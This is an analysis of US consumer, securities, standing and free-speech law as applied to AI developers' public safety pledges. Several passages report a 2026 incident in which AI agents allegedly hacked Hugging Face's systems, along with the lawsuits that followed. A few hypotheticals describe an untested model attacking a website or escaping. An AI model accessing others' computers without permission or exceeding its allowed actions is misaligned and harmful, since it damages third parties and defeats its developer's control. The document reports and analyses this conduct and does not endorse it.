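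In 2023 the appeals court in New York applied that warning and ended the class action. It asked, in effect, what would have happened if Goldman had told the truth in equally general terms. An admission that the bank sometimes struggled with conflicts of interest would probably have surprised few investors. Goldman also had evidence that its share price had not moved on 36 earlier dates when the press reported on its conflicts. The price moved in April 2010 because of news of a serious government fraud case.

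Suppose a listed AI developer says that "safety guides everything we do", and a newspaper later reveals that the developer released a named model without testing whether it could help build weapons. The shares fall 20%. Under the Goldman ruling, shareholders could not assume that the slogan had inflated the price by 20%. They would need evidence that an equally general admission, such as "safety sometimes gives way to deadlines", would have lowered the price. If the developer had said that it tests every model for this danger, the revelation would directly contradict its statement.

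A mismatch would not block a case by the SEC in the same way, because the agency doesn't have to prove reliance.

### Why consumer law can be less forgiving

The test in consumer law is how an ordinary customer would understand the words, and that customer may know far less than an investor. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by a drug company's investors over a slogan that the federal drug regulator had warned the company about. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit deems company's snappy slogan inadequate support for securities fraud* (2025) explains that the test in securities law is how a reasonable investor would understand the slogan, not how a consumer or medical professional would, so the warning did not settle whether the slogan had misled investors.

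Tesla's customers have also done better so far than its shareholders. A judge in the Northern District of California let groups of Californian buyers sue over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025). The claim was on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla sold directly to customers and didn't use traditional advertising, so almost everyone who paid thousands of dollars for the self-driving package had probably read that page.

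The judge didn't extend this reasoning to Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, because the buyers had not shown that nearly all of them had seen it. Tesla has appealed the ruling. The customers also succeeded partly because their best claim was about hardware already in the car, while the investors challenged comparisons and forecasts. For AI developers, the ruling suggests that a safety claim on the page where people subscribe to a chatbot is riskier than the same words in a long policy document.

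Courts in consumer cases still recognise puffery. In a New York case against Nuna, which makes child car seats, a judge treated "premium" and "expertly engineered" as opinions. But Nuna's statements about safety standards and rigorous testing could support a legal claim, according to *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats* (2026). Parents buy a car seat to protect a child, so they have good reason to take such statements literally. The same argument would help a state that challenges a company's claims about a chatbot for teenagers.

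#### Coca-Cola's environmental goals

In *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024), a court came close to rejecting the idea that consumer protection law exempts aspirational statements. An environmental group sued under the District of Columbia's consumer law, alleging that Coca-Cola presented itself as sustainable while remaining a huge source of plastic pollution. The company had published recycling goals and made broader statements such as "Our planet matters."

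The trial judge dismissed the suit against Coca-Cola, partly because the company's statements were aspirational. The District's highest court reversed in August 2024. It held that an aspirational statement can mislead if it leads consumers to think a company is making a serious effort when it isn't. The court also considered the impression the statements created together, so Coca-Cola could not defeat the case by showing that each sentence was harmless on its own.

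An AI developer that publishes dozens of pages about safety would be vulnerable to this approach. Each page might promise little, but a reader could reasonably conclude from all of them together that the company tests its models thoroughly. However, the ruling only let the case continue, and it does not bind courts elsewhere.

#### JBS's net-zero pledge

New York's case against JBS supports the same point, but less strongly. JBS, the world's largest meat company, said it would reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, meaning it would remove or offset whatever it still emitted. One advertisement promised bacon, chicken wings and steak with net-zero emissions. New York's attorney general sued the company's American business in February 2024, alleging that JBS had no workable plan to reach net zero and intended to produce more meat.

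New York sued JBS in 2024 over its pledge to reach net zero by 2040. The state didn't have to wait for the deadline because it claimed that JBS was misleading consumers about what it was doing at the time. A judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2025 but allowed the state to try again. JBS settled that November for $1.1 million and agreed to describe net zero as a goal, not a pledge or commitment. No court decided whether the original wording was deceptive.

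The settlement suggests that calling a promise a "commitment" carries more legal risk than calling it a "goal". AI developers often use the word "commitment", including in the names of the pledges they signed at the White House and in Seoul.

### Applying the tests to AI companies' statements

The quotations in this table come from the companies' or governments' texts. The other columns are an assessment based on the cases above, since no court has yet ruled on whether these statements are puffery.

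| Statement | Kind | Would it survive a puffery defence? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety is "core to our mission" | Aspiration | Probably not alone, though it could add to an overall impression | Nothing to measure |
| White House commitments, 2023: companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams | Mostly aspiration | Probably not | No one can say how much power is enough |
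| Seoul commitments, 2024: "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Intention | Probably, once a company has published clear thresholds | The company sets the thresholds and can change them |
| White House accord, 2026: companies "are committed to doing this" on controls and audits | Intention | Probably for hiring an auditor, less so for the quality of controls | No deadline |
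| Anthropic: models "protected by two-party controls" | Present fact | Almost certainly | Proving that the controls were missing |
| OpenAI, 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for alignment work | Intention, with some present fact | Almost certainly | Proving that it was false in 2023, and that it mattered to the claimant |

In July 2023, OpenAI made the 20% pledge that Florida cites in its complaint. The pledged compute (computing power) was meant for a team run by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher. Both left in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

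That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. Florida later alleged a figure of 1% to 2%, which is consistent with that report, but no court has tested either claim.

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date," so its records should show how much that was. But the four-year period could mean an equal amount each year or very little until the end, and OpenAI might count safety work by other teams toward the 20%.

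Even if the team received almost nothing, a court would still have to decide what OpenAI intended in 2023. The refused requests came later, and the court in the Tesla case warned against using later events to prove that an earlier statement was false. A July 2023 budget that set aside no computing power for the team would be much better evidence. OpenAI wrote in the present tense that it was dedicating the computing power, so such a budget would undermine both the stated intention and the suggestion that the work had begun.

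Materiality is the harder problem in a consumer case. Few people probably chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research teams. Private investors had more reason to care, although some might have preferred OpenAI to spend that computing power on products. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so AI researchers deciding where to work were the readers most likely to have acted on it. A researcher who accepted part of their pay in OpenAI equity because of the pledge might be able to argue that they were also an investor.

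## Who can sue over a promise made to everyone?

Consumer and securities laws mainly protect buyers. If a developer promises not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the promise matters most to the people who might be infected, but most of them have bought neither a subscription nor a share. Few have the kind of stake that an OpenAI researcher with equity might claim. Someone who wants to enforce the promise privately usually has to show that it mattered to a purchase, that a buyer relied on it, and that they personally lost something.

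### Do customers care how a developer tests its models?

A claim can be material even if it has nothing to do with how well a product works. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers did not allege that the locks were defective, but complained that locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." contained Taiwanese screws or parts assembled in Mexico. The California Supreme Court let the case continue because some people care how and where a company makes its products. The court's examples included kosher food and conflict-free diamonds. A promise to test models with outside biologists is the same type of claim because it describes how the developer makes its product.

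These promises also seem to matter commercially. A bank that lets an AI agent into its computer systems has to trust the agent's developer, and large companies often send software suppliers long security questionnaires before buying. An individual might reasonably prefer to give private information to a company that seems careful.

However, many people probably choose a chatbot because it is good, cheap or already on their phone. A pledge about catastrophic risk also gives a customer little private benefit. Switching from a careless developer to a careful one makes sense as a protest, but it barely protects the customer from a pandemic, because the careless developer still has its other customers.

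Courts have been less sympathetic to buyers when a company has kept quiet about how it makes a product. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the chocolate maker did not have to disclose on its labels that its suppliers might use child labour, because this was unrelated to the chocolate's central function. A developer that says nothing about its internal tests could cite that ruling, but one that describes them falsely would face the same kind of claim as Kwikset did.

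The FTC can start by presuming that express claims and safety claims are material, but a private claimant usually needs evidence that they are. A survey could help by making people choose between chatbots that differ in price, speed, accuracy and safety testing. This method, called conjoint analysis, can estimate how much extra people would pay for the testing. Asking people whether they care about AI safety would be nearly useless, because most will say yes. The survey should use the developer's actual wording and distinguish between tests that protect users and tests that protect the wider world.

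Evidence of what customers did would be even better. One test would be whether OpenAI's customers cancelled more often than its rivals' customers after the attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026. Incidents at other developers would complicate the comparison, but a sharp rise in cancellations among customers who had visited OpenAI's safety pages would be hard to attribute to other causes. Developers may also have tested different versions of their sales pages. If the word "safe" brought in more subscribers, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody cared about it.

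Pledges about containment and security would probably meet this test for business customers, who might suffer directly if a model escaped. It is much less clear that individual subscribers pay anything for a promise about biological weapons.

### Must a customer have read the pledge?

A private claimant can sue over a material promise only if it influenced someone. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), smokers accused cigarette companies of hiding the dangers of smoking for decades. The California Supreme Court held that only the smokers leading the class action, not every class member, had to prove reliance. Those smokers didn't have to show that the deception was their only reason for buying cigarettes, and a judge could infer reliance if the deception was material. Because the advertising campaign had been so long and widespread, they didn't have to identify particular advertisements.

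Subscribers might argue that three years of safety policies, interviews and system cards amount to a similar campaign, but *Haskins v. Symantec* (2016) would make that difficult. In that case, a customer said the maker of her antivirus software had hidden a theft of its source code. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because she had not read any specific false statement, and it didn't think Symantec's statements resembled the tobacco companies' decades of advertising. Very few chatbot users have read a system card, so a claim based on one would probably fail for the same reason. A sentence on the sign-up page is far more useful to subscribers, as the Tesla buyers found.

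Some states ask for less. New York's consumer law doesn't require reliance, though the claimant must still show that the deception caused an injury.

The usual injury in these cases is overpayment. A subscriber could claim that they paid $20 a month for a tested model and received an untested one that was worth less, even if it never harmed them. The difference in value is hard to measure. If the subscription cost the same before and after the developer dropped its tests, the price alone shows no loss, and the subscriber would need something like the conjoint survey described above.

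Judges may also doubt that an unrealised risk lowers a product's value. In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017), car owners argued that they had overpaid because hackers could take control of their cars. No one had hacked these owners' cars, and the Ninth Circuit found the claimed loss too speculative without evidence that the cars had lost value. A subscriber who can point to an express false statement is in a stronger position than those owners, because the subscriber's complaint is that the product wasn't what the seller described.

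### What counts as a loss?

California once allowed almost anyone to sue under its Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Marc Kasky could therefore sue Nike in 1998 over its statements about factory conditions without claiming any loss of his own. In 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice. Kasky could not bring the same case today unless he had, for example, bought shoes because of what Nike said.

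*Kwikset* made the new rule fairly easy for buyers to meet. A person who paid for a product and would not have bought it without the false claim has lost money, even if the product works. A small payment can therefore support a claim, even in a case about a much graver harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, accuse OpenAI of deceptive business practices under this law and of making a defective product (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Their son had paid a monthly fee for ChatGPT since January of that year, according to an article on the website of their lawyers, Edelson PC. The fee helps show lost money, but the case is mainly about his death, which the product liability and negligence claims address.

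Users of the free version have a harder time suing. They could argue that they paid with their personal data. Federal judges in California have disagreed about this argument, ruling against Facebook's users in 2011 and for Google's in 2021. But the Google case concerned data allegedly taken without permission, whereas free users lose nothing when a company breaks a promise to test its models, unless a model then does something like delete their files.

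The Constitution also requires anyone seeking damages in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them recover damages for the false alert because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the others had not suffered a concrete injury, since the alert had stayed in the bureau's files. People at risk of future harm can seek an injunction, but only if the harm is imminent and substantial.

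It is very difficult for a worried citizen to sue in federal court over a promise made to everyone. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had the safety measures it had itself called for. He complained, among other things, that OpenAI had abandoned its pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. It also had a strong argument that he lacked standing, because he shared the danger he described with everyone else in Hawaii.

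### The bystander who never heard the promise

Suppose a developer falsely says that it tests every model for hacking ability, and one of its untested models then destroys a small company's website. The company's owner has never used the developer's products or read its policies. The owner has lost money, but not because they believed anything the developer said.

The owner would do better to leave the promise out of the main claim. California's reliance rule applies to claims about deception, so someone who loses money because of conduct that is unlawful or unfair for another reason may be able to sue under the same statute without showing reliance. Ordinary injury law also covers strangers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman sued the OpenAI Foundation in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former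 boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her. Because she was the target of another person's use of the product, she doesn't need to show that she trusted OpenAI's marketing.

One injury claim, negligent undertaking, comes close to enforcing a promise. A person who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to start. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard did not have to run one, but once it did and ships depended on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working. The individual complaint against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law published in June 2026 includes this claim.

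A bystander could argue that a developer which promised to monitor its agents had taken on a similar task. But the claimant must normally show that the careless performance increased the danger, or that someone relied on it. Many courts also require more than a bare promise, so a developer that set up a monitoring system and then ignored its alarms would be more exposed to liability than one that announced a system and never built it. That is an odd result if the aim is to make companies keep their word.

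### Which investors can sue?

Investors, too, have to show a purchase or sale. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), an antitrust settlement had required a company to offer cheap shares to shops that had used its trading stamps. One shop said the company had deliberately made its prospectus gloomy so that the shops would turn down the offer. The Supreme Court held that only people who had bought or sold securities could sue under Rule 10b-5. It worried that otherwise anyone could claim, with little evidence but their own word, that they would have traded.

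The rule excludes the general public and also some people who owned shares throughout. An Anthropic shareholder who is thinking of selling might read a false statement that every new model has passed its safety tests, and keep the shares until their price collapses. The shareholder lost money because of the statement but made no trade. California allows such "holder" claims under state law if investors can show exactly what they would have done had they known the truth. But in *Merrill Lynch v. Dabit* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute blocks large class actions making these claims, so only investors with big losses are likely to sue.

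Claims over a registration statement are also narrower because investors must show that they bought shares registered under it. When the software company Slack listed its shares in 2019, existing holders could sell 118 million registered shares and another 165 million that were exempt from registration. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and sued under Section 11 when the price fell. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court held that he had to show that his shares were among the registered ones. He could not show this because modern trading systems pool shares, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the dismissal of his remaining claims in 2025.

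People who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering can easily trace them to it. Buyers on the open market should also be able to do so as long as every share trading came from the offering. Once founders, employees or early investors start selling unregistered shares on the same exchange, a later buyer may be unable to prove which kind they own. They could still sue under Rule 10b-5, but they would have to prove scienter.

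### Enforcers who do not need a loss of their own

Most of these obstacles don't apply when a government sues. The FTC and state attorneys general don't have to prove a loss of their own, and they generally don't have to prove that a customer read the promise. Local officials in California, including the city attorney of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can also sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. New York's attorney general can bring investment fraud cases under the state's Martin Act without proving intent or reliance.

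In California's case against OpenAI, a private claimant would have to explain which consumer lost what because of the company's statements, but the attorney general can seek penalties without doing so.

A government case may also help claimants who lack evidence. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that discovery in the suit, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

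The disadvantage is that nobody can make an attorney general sue. The District of Columbia's consumer law addresses this in an unusual way, by letting nonprofits that promote consumers' interests sue on their behalf. The group must have a sufficient connection to the subject, and the consumers must have been able to sue on their own. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel* (2021), a case about advertisements that called Hormel's meat "natural", the District's highest court held that such a group doesn't need an injury of its own to sue.

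The same law let Earth Island sue Coca-Cola, and it suits safety pledges better than most laws do. A practice can violate it "whether or not" any consumer was actually misled or harmed, and its definition of a consumer includes someone who merely receives a service, so users of a free chatbot probably count. A company may gain little by moving the case to federal court, because a federal judge who finds no concrete injury normally has to send it back. But a false statement must still concern a material fact, so a consumer group can't win over a false statement about how a developer tests for biological weapons if District residents don't care about that testing.

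### When a competitor sues

Rivals have the money and expertise to check a developer's claims. The Lanham Act, a federal law best known for protecting trademarks, lets businesses sue over false advertising. It covers statements about a company's "commercial activities" as well as its products, so a false claim about safety testing could qualify.

The Supreme Court explained who can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark, a printer maker, had allegedly told companies that refilled its cartridges that it was illegal to use chips made by Static Control. The Court allowed Static Control's claim even though the two companies were not direct competitors. A claimant must have lost sales or suffered harm to its reputation, and the loss must flow directly from the deception, usually because misled customers took their business elsewhere. Consumers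 cannot sue under the act, even if the advertisement misled them.

A developer that pays for months of testing might argue that a rival won a hospital's business by falsely claiming to do the same. The hospital's purchasing records could show whether the claim decided the contract. An evaluation firm might also have a case if a developer falsely said the firm had approved its model, since that could damage the firm's reputation. Hugging Face's loss is different because it came from the attack, not from customers who believed OpenAI.

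The statement must also be part of commercial advertising or promotion. Sales material for business customers would count, and a system card written partly to attract those customers might count too. A pledge signed at the White House is a weaker basis for a suit unless the company later used it to sell something.

So far the leading developers do not seem to have sued each other over safety pledges, and they have good reasons not to. A company that sued would have to let its rival examine its tests and internal messages. That is a considerable risk for any of the large developers, since they have made similar promises and several have had embarrassing incidents.

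### The nonprofit suits of 2026

Two lawsuits in San Francisco are testing whether charities can sue when the obvious claimant doesn't. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

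LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. Normally, only the owner or lessee of an affected computer can sue directly under that law, and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked LASST's own systems. It is therefore using the alleged violation to sue under the unlawful prong of the Unfair Competition Law. It also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an order to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

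Four other nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. According to Nagle, in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, they make a single claim under the Unfair Competition Law, that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They want the court to stop the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, and to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

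Neither suit appears to depend on a broken safety pledge. The November complaint instead quotes warnings about catastrophe from the companies' executives as evidence that they knew the danger. This avoids the problems of materiality and reliance, because the nonprofits don't have to show that anyone believed a reassuring statement. But a victory would therefore be little indication of whether a court will enforce a developer's public promises.

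#### Can a charity's lost working hours count as an injury?

Both sets of claimants say they lost resources because they had to respond to the companies' conduct. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack, and that it has given three such briefings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The November claimants say they had to move resources from other planned work to address threatened harms from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*.

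California's highest court has supported the theory. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that staff time spent this way can count as a loss of money or property if the organisation is responding to a practice that threatens its mission and the spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

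OpenAI could argue that LASST's mission is to educate people about dangerous technology, so the briefings were its normal work and not a diversion from it. It might also argue that the briefings were preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's best evidence would be records of a specific project that its staff put aside in July or August, before they began planning the case.

The companies could also argue that the Aetna ruling relied on an older reading of federal standing law that the US Supreme Court has since narrowed. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court held that a group cannot create standing for itself by spending money to oppose something. State courts don't normally have to follow federal rules on standing, but Proposition 64 expressly referred to the Constitution's injury requirement. A trial judge in San Francisco would still have to follow Aetna, so this argument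 is more likely to matter on appeal.

A California statute in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This won't solve the problem for LASST, because the statute applies where the AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". LASST would first have to persuade the judge that it suffered a harm.

The November claimants also face California's limit on public nuisance suits, which a private person can normally bring only if the nuisance has injured them in some special way. The companies will probably object that the nonprofits are using the Unfair Competition Law to avoid that limit. Public Citizen and its partners could reply that the Unfair Competition Law has long let people sue over violations of rules they couldn't enforce directly, and that their diverted spending is an injury the general public doesn't share.

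OpenAI has called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant in the November case had filed a response by the following day. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Meta declined to comment. No judge seems to have ruled on standing in either suit by late November.

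### Which routes are open to whom

The table covers a case in which a developer has made a false public statement about its safety testing. "Consumer law" means the state and District of Columbia statutes discussed above, which differ in their details.

| Claimant | Consumer law | Securities law | Other routes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subscriber** | Yes, for overpayment or another loss | No | Contract, if the terms include the promise; injury claims | Showing that the statement affected the purchase |
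| **Free user** | In California, only with lost money or property; a nonprofit may sue for users in the District | No | Injury claims, if the model harmed them | They paid nothing |
| **Shareholder** | Not for a fall in the share price | Rule 10b-5 after a purchase or sale; Section 11 for traceable shares | A suit against directors on the company's behalf | Scienter, or tracing the shares |
| **Competitor** | Sometimes | No | Lanham Act | Proving lost sales or reputation, and exposing its own records |
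| **Bystander** | In California, for a loss caused by unlawful or unfair conduct | No | Negligence, including negligent undertaking; nuisance, with a special injury | They did not rely on the statement |
| **Charity** | In the District, on consumers' behalf; in California, if it lost resources of its own | No, unless it traded the shares | Few | Showing a loss that was not just its normal work |
| **Attorney general** | Yes, without a loss or reliance | In some states, under state law | Public nuisance | Showing that the statement mattered to consumers |

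## When does the First Amendment protect what a company says about safety?

An attorney general who sues over a safety pledge avoids most of the obstacles that private claimants face, but the First Amendment still limits the government's power to punish speech. The company's protection depends largely on whether a court treats its statement as commercial speech or as part of a public debate.

### Why advertising gets less protection

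Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale. The US Supreme Court has protected truthful advertising since the 1970s, but governments can ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. A company can be liable for such speech even if the mistake was honest.

Speech on public questions gets much stronger protection. A government that restricts it because of its content must normally show that no milder measure would serve a compelling interest. The First Amendment even protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to charge a man who had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. The government can still punish fraud, but ICLE stresses that a false statement alone doesn't prove it. The government generally must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant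 to mislead.

The California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) lists three reasons for treating commercial speech differently from other speech. Sellers can check claims about their own products more easily than a reporter can check a story. They need to advertise, so a duty to be accurate is unlikely to silence them. And governments have long regulated sales, which justifies regulating statements closely tied to sales.

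The first reason fits AI developers well, because often only the developer knows whether it ran a test. The second fits less well, because a company can hardly sell a chatbot without advertising it, but it could sell one without publishing a long safety document.

Many statements about AI risk are both commercial and political. A developer might write, "We test every model for its ability to help build weapons, and Congress should make our competitors do the same." The first half describes the company's product, and the second is an argument about legislation. The Supreme Court considered a similar mixture in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), where a condom maker's pamphlets also discussed venereal disease and family planning. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech and warned that advertisers can't protect false product claims just by mentioning public issues.

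### What Nike said about its factories

The closest precedent for an AI company defending its own conduct is *Kasky v. Nike*. In 1997 Nike had revenue of $9.2 billion and spent almost $1 billion on advertising and marketing. Subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia made most of its products, and most of the workers were women under 24. Beginning in October 1996, television and newspaper reports carried allegations that these factories paid less than the legal minimum wage, forced people to work overtime, tolerated physical and sexual abuse, and exposed workers to toxic chemicals.

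Nike replied that the workers were protected from abuse, received free meals and health care, and earned on average twice the local minimum wage. It said the factories obeyed local laws on pay, hours and safety. Nike made these claims in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

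Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's consumer laws, alleging that its claims were false. He wanted Nike to give up money it had gained and run a court-approved campaign correcting its statements. Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the statements part of a public debate.

### The three-part test

The California Supreme Court reversed them in May 2002 by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion set out a test for cases about consumer deception, which looks at three things:

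1. **The speaker** is usually someone who sells goods or services, or acts for a seller.
2. **The intended audience** is likely to be actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who may influence them.
3. **The content** consists of factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

Nike sold shoes, so it met the first part of the test. University athletic departments bought many of its shoes, and Kasky alleged that Nike also meant its press releases and letters to newspapers to reach shoppers. One letter to an editor supported this allegation because it urged people to remember Nike's record on factory conditions "during the shopping season". As for content, Nike was describing its own operations and could check the facts.

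Nike argued that it was taking part in an international debate. Kennard answered that Nike's opinions about globalisation, or about how far companies should be responsible for foreign factories, were fully protected, but that its factual claims about its own factories did not get full protection. She added that no law had forced Nike to combine the two. She cited a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court let the FTC act against an egg producers' association that had denied there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease. The association's statements were commercial speech even though it, too, was replying to critics.

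Justice Ming Chin, joined by Justice Marvin Baxter, objected that the ruling favoured Nike's critics, whose mistakes had full First Amendment protection, while Nike could be sued for any of its own. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, in her own dissent, thought Nike's business claims were impossible to separate from the public issue because its labour practices *were* the public issue.

Chin's complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but Nike knew far more about its factories than its critics did. Brown's objection is harder to answer, because a company accused of running sweatshops can't say much in its defence without describing its factories.

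### How the case ended without an answer

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal. According to the argument transcript, Nike's lawyer said the California ruling left the company no option but to "talk in vague generalities". Vague statements would also have been legally safer, because judges dismiss them as puffery.

On 26 June 2003 the Court dismissed Nike's appeal without deciding it. Justice John Paul Stevens cited procedural defects, including the lack of a final judgment from the California courts, according to *Supreme Court dismisses Nike commercial speech appeal* (2003) by RCFP, a press freedom group that had supported Nike. He also called Nike's statements a "blending of commercial speech and debate on issues of public importance", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky*. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide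 the case at once because he feared that companies would otherwise stay silent.

The New York Times reported that Nike's lawyers thought these opinions would help them end the case before trial. Nike instead settled that September for $1.5 million, which went to the Fair Labor Association (2003), a nonprofit that monitors factories and whose participating companies included Nike. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

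Nike also did not publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report and said it would limit its media appearances in California, according to RCFP's *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003). That supports Breyer's fear, at least in the short term. Nike resumed its reports in 2005 and published a list of its factories, but by then California's voters had made it much harder for people like Kasky to sue.

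### Applying the test to AI companies

California's trial judges have to follow *Kasky*, including in the state's suit against OpenAI. Federal courts and courts in other states can define commercial speech more narrowly.

Most of a system card would probably count as commercial speech. The developer sells the model, and the card reports facts about it, such as how often it refused dangerous requests in tests. Business customers read these cards, and so do journalists who influence other buyers. The developer's best argument is that the card's purpose isn't to advertise the model, since it lists the model's failures. Proof that sales staff sent the card to customers would weaken that argument.

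Some conclusions in a system card may be protected as scientific opinion. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a drug company's lawsuit over a rival's journal article because the article's conclusions concerned a question on which scientists disagreed. The company had not alleged that the data were invented. By that reasoning, a developer's judgement that its test results show a low risk would be harder to challenge than its claim to have run the tests.

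A safety policy is more mixed because it can combine descriptions of the company's operations, such as "Two people must approve access to our model weights," with political speech, such as a passage on what governments should require. The intended audience may also be disputed, since customers, regulators and researchers all read these policies. The California court said that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers stays commercial even if the company also hopes to influence investors or lawmakers, but that reasoning might not cover a policy written mainly for regulators. Promises about future models are also an awkward fit because the test requires factual claims, though a state could argue that such a promise implies a fact about the company's present plans.

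An essay by a chief executive usually has much stronger protection. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development across the industry, he was arguing about public policy. But if an executive's essay also said that outside evaluators already checked every one of the company's models, a California court could consider that sentence separately. The company would probably argue, as Brown did, that no laboratory can discuss whether laboratories control their models without describing its own controls. A line urging businesses to choose the company because it is safer would greatly weaken that defence, as the shopping-season letter did for Nike.

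Consumer law is least likely to reach testimony to a legislature, because the audience is lawmakers and the First Amendment separately protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to railroads' deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against trucking companies. California also shields statements made in legislative proceedings from most civil claims. A witness who lies to Congress can face criminal charges, but prosecutors must prove intent. If the company later put a video of the testimony on its sales page, it would be making the same claim to customers.

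### California's law against suits that target public debate

A private claimant in California may also face a special motion to strike. In 1992 the state passed a law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs. Typically, a property developer sues residents who oppose its plans, hoping the legal bills will silence them. Under the law, a defendant can use the motion to ask the judge, early in the case, to throw out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show, with evidence, that the claim has at least some merit. The motion normally pauses discovery, and a claimant who loses the motion usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees for it.

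This could defeat a lawsuit by a subscriber who suspects that a developer skipped its promised tests, because the proof would be in the company's records, which the subscriber could not normally demand while the motion was pending.

In 2003 California's legislature limited the state's anti-SLAPP law because companies were using it against ordinary consumer cases. One exemption closely follows the test in *Kasky*. It covers suits over a seller's factual statements about its own business or products, made to promote sales to customers, even if the subject is an important public issue. The California Supreme Court held in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010) that the claimant must prove that the exemption applies. A subscriber could probably prove this for a safety claim on a sign-up page, but not for an executive's essay about the future of AI.

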